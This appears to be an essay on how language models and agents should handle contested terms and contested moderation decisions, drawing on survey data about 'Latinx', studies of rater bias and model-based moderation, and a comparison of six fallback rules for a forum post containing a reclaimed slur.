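A model should not correct people just because they use a contested term. KFF, a health policy organisation, calls "unborn child" a non-medical term that refers to no consistent stage of development. That is a reason to avoid it in a medical summary, but if a woman who is 14 weeks pregnant wants help telling her parents about the baby, the model should write "baby".

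A writer can often avoid a contested noun such as "fetus". "The bill would ban abortion after 15 weeks" doesn't need one. Religion Stylebook's *abortion* entry similarly recommends that journalists describe a person's view instead of writing "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Avoiding the noun doesn't work when the topic is the fetus itself, as in a bill that would let courts appoint a guardian for one.

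### A word designed to be neutral

"Latinx" began as a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina". *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019* (Noé-Bustamante, Martinez and Lopez, 2024) reports a Pew survey from November 2023 in which 47 per cent of Hispanic adults in the United States had heard of the word, up from 23 per cent in 2019. Only 4 per cent had used it to describe themselves, compared with 3 per cent in 2019. Among those who knew the word, the share who thought people should not use it for the whole Hispanic population rose from 65 to 75 per cent (Latin Times, *Awareness for the term "Latinx" has doubled since 2019*).

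About 35 per cent of all Hispanic adults therefore knew the word "Latinx" and rejected it, 12 per cent knew it and did not reject it, and 53 per cent had never heard of it. The word doesn't favour men or women, but using it takes a side in the disagreement over whether "Latino" leaves anyone out. Another alternative, "Latine", has since emerged, according to the Associated Press' *Awareness of 'Latinx' increases among US Latinos* (2024).

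As with manners, a survey is a useful guide to what to call people, because the answer depends largely on what they want to be called. A model writing about the whole population has good reason to use "Hispanic" or "Latino". If it is writing a biography of someone who uses "Latinx", that person's choice should count for more than the survey. If it is drafting a state government document in Arkansas, neither the survey nor the person's choice may matter, because the governor banned "Latinx" from such documents in 2023, according to Pew's *Latinos* (2024).

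### Whose idea of offensive?

Moderation leaves a model even less room to reflect disagreement than a summary does. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky and let them answer only "yes" or "no". Bluesky's definition of "rude" covers disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose", and people who disagree about politics will often disagree about which comments are constructive.

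For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate how offensive 15 posts were and answer questions about their own beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one), as did more conservative raters (−0.37). But conservatives were somewhat more offended than liberals by posts that merely contained swearing (0.17). Race mattered less than beliefs. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. The racist-beliefs scale counts denying that racial inequality exists as a racist belief, so a critic could say that it partly measures politics.

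Moderation systems trained on such ratings reflect some raters' standards more than others'. On anti-Black posts, scores from Perspective, a Google tool that many platforms used, correlated more strongly with the judgements of raters who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of raters who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

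In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) wanted platforms to choose their raters openly. Their software, trained on 17,280 people's ratings of about 107,000 comments, predicts how each person would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury by race, gender and politics, for example six women and six men. The software then draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and uses the median of those averages as the verdict.

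Sixteen moderators from Discord and Reddit designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of raters. These juries reached a different decision from an ordinary classifier on 13.6 per cent of comments. Those comments were more divisive than the rest, with two random raters disagreeing about them 46 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the others. Some of the changes may not be due to who sat on the juries, because the jury software also predicted the original pool's average rating better than the ordinary classifier did.

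Choosing raters from a group raises a further problem, because members of the same group can disagree. Gordon and colleagues' software models individuals for this reason. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that attitudes vary within a community towards reclaimed slurs (insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves), and that automated moderation fails to capture this variation.

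### What newer models do

*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats Perspective's coming retirement as part of a wider move to moderation by language models. The choice of model matters a great deal. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems more than 1.3 million artificial sentences that differed only in details such as the group they mentioned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the systems' average scores for hateful sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.42 to 0.94, and for those about Christians from 0.59 to 0.97. Scores don't mean the same thing in every system, so part of the spread may reflect different scales. But the systems also applied different criteria. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *ai platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from the French company Mistral treated a slur as harmful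 even in a sentence praising the group, while others went by the overall sentiment.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2's ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were with ratings from people of different ages. The model's average rating was about 14 percentage points away from that of people aged 18 to 34 and 28 points away from that of people aged 50 and over. Telling the model to answer as someone of a particular background did not reduce the 28-point error for the older group. Correcting it with 200 human ratings, about 26 from the older group, reduced that error to 5 points. A few real ratings therefore improved the estimate of a group's average far more than telling the model to imagine the group's answers.

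### An agent that writes the rules

A head teacher might ask an agent to update a pupil handbook that doesn't say which toilets transgender pupils should use. PRRI's figure of 54 per cent support for bathroom laws doesn't help, because a handbook either includes a rule or doesn't. If the agent adds a rule either way, it has made a decision that the school might not notice until a parent complains.

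The law may determine what the handbook must say. California passed a law in 2013 that entitles pupils to use facilities matching their gender identity, and Arkansas passed one in 2023 that requires public schools to go by sex at birth. Where the law leaves a choice, the agent can write the rest of the handbook, mark the paragraph on facilities as undecided, and give the school board the options. This is little trouble for the school, and the board, unlike the agent, is answerable to parents.

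Some disputes allow a middle course. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examines how models treat restricted books, with responses ranging from refusal to warning. An agent managing a school library could likewise keep a disputed book and attach a warning, although parents who want the book removed would say this sides against them.

### Six rules for one post

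A developer can give a model a fallback rule for cases like these. To see how such rules differ, imagine a forum with 900 straight members and 100 gay or bisexual members. A gay man greets his friends there with a reclaimed slur. Sixty per cent of the straight members (540 people) and 20 per cent of the gay and bisexual members (20 people) want the post removed, so 560 members would remove it and 440 would keep it. The forum's published rule is "no slurs", with no exceptions.

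| Fallback rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the institution's wording | Remove | The rule makes no exception for reclaimed slurs |
| Follow local law | No answer | In the United States the post is lawful, and the forum may keep or remove it |
| Follow the majority | Remove | 56% want it removed |
| Choose what the worst-off group objects to least | Keep | Removal would go against 80% of gay and bisexual members; keeping it would go against 60% of straight members |
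| Choose at random in proportion to opinion | Remove, with a probability of 56% | The draw follows the members' shares |
| Hand the decision back | Undecided | A human moderator has to choose |

**Following the institution's wording** has the strongest case for everyday moderation, because users can read the rule beforehand and know whom to complain to. But models often fail to apply the rule they are given. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models with separate rules against offensive wording, hostile intent and usable instructions for causing harm. On one large set of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94 per cent of those that broke the rule on wording but only 33 per cent of those that broke the rule on intent. These figures are approximate, because the correct answers came from another model's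 scores, which people only partly checked. If the forum changed its rule to "no slurs meant to insult", the verdict would depend on judging intent, which GPT-5.2 did worst in that test.

Companies other than the institution may also apply rules. In the rudeness part of the Bluesky test, the filter on Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted GPT-5, flagged 136 posts, while Google's filter flagged one.

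**Local law.** A law gives a clear answer about Arkansas documents and none about most rude posts.

Following the majority ignores how much a decision matters to each person, as pooling ratings does in training. The damage is also hard to undo after training. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tried three ways of repairing classifiers trained on majority labels, and none recovered their accuracy on contested posts. It concludes that minority communities need to be represented among the raters.

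**The worst-off group.** This rule protects people whom a majority can ignore, but the result depends on how somebody divides the members. Suppose 200 of the same 1,000 members are religious, and 180 of them want the post removed, as do 380 of the other 800, so the total is still 560. The rule now favours removing the post, although nobody has changed their mind, because keeping it goes against 90 per cent of the religious members, while removing it goes against 52.5 per cent of the others. A developer could instead give priority to the group with the most at stake, but the members would probably disagree about which group that is.

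A lottery gives every opinion some weight, and some evidence suggests that it treats minorities better than majority voting does. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated teams of 20 moderators, using most of the ratings that Gordon and colleagues had used. In the main version, one randomly chosen rater decided each comment, which amounts to a lottery weighted by the team's opinions. Chen and Lee then measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group had been removed. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users did as well as other users once they made up about 40 per cent of the team. They had to make up about 70 per cent when the majority of five moderators decided, although that version relied partly on predicted ratings.

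Even the lottery left Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users with the least protection when the team had the same makeup as the American population. The measure also counts only what people are spared from reading, so it leaves out the loss to a user whose harmless greeting is removed, which is the main complaint in the forum case.

Deciding by chance also has practical faults. Two identical posts would get different treatment 49 per cent of the time. A user whose post was removed could repost it, and with three attempts would have an 82 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The forum could prevent this by drawing once and applying the result to every similar post, but it would then be following a fixed rule chosen at random.

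**Handing the decision back** to a person takes time, and the post must be either visible or hidden in the meantime, so the forum still needs a default. If 5 per cent of 10,000 daily posts were this contested, checking them for a minute each would take more than eight hours. A company may have the staff for that, but a volunteer could not do it alone. For a school handbook, with perhaps one or two such paragraphs a year, handing the decision back is the best of the six options.

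### What the percentages are good for

The forum's 56 per cent leads to removal under the majority rule and to a weighted draw under the lottery. The worst-off rule needs a breakdown by group, and the rules based on law and on the institution's wording do not use opinion. A developer with an accurate distribution report must therefore still choose a rule, and people who disagree about the post may also disagree about the rule. Gordon and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers that predict, say, that 60 per cent of raters will call a comment toxic. A moderator can decide from that figure alone only if the aim is always to satisfy the largest number of people.

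Reporting how views are distributed is not a general solution to contested norms, because it works only where the user wants to know what people think or will make the decision themselves. It can still improve a decision that somebody else makes. A human moderator who learns that 60 per cent of straight members but only 20 per cent of gay and bisexual members would remove the greeting has a better idea of what the dispute is about than one who sees only a flag. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) describes a model that provides similar information. It gives a score for the crowd and marks whether a particular rater's group would be more or less offended than the crowd, but its output still ends with a yes or a no.
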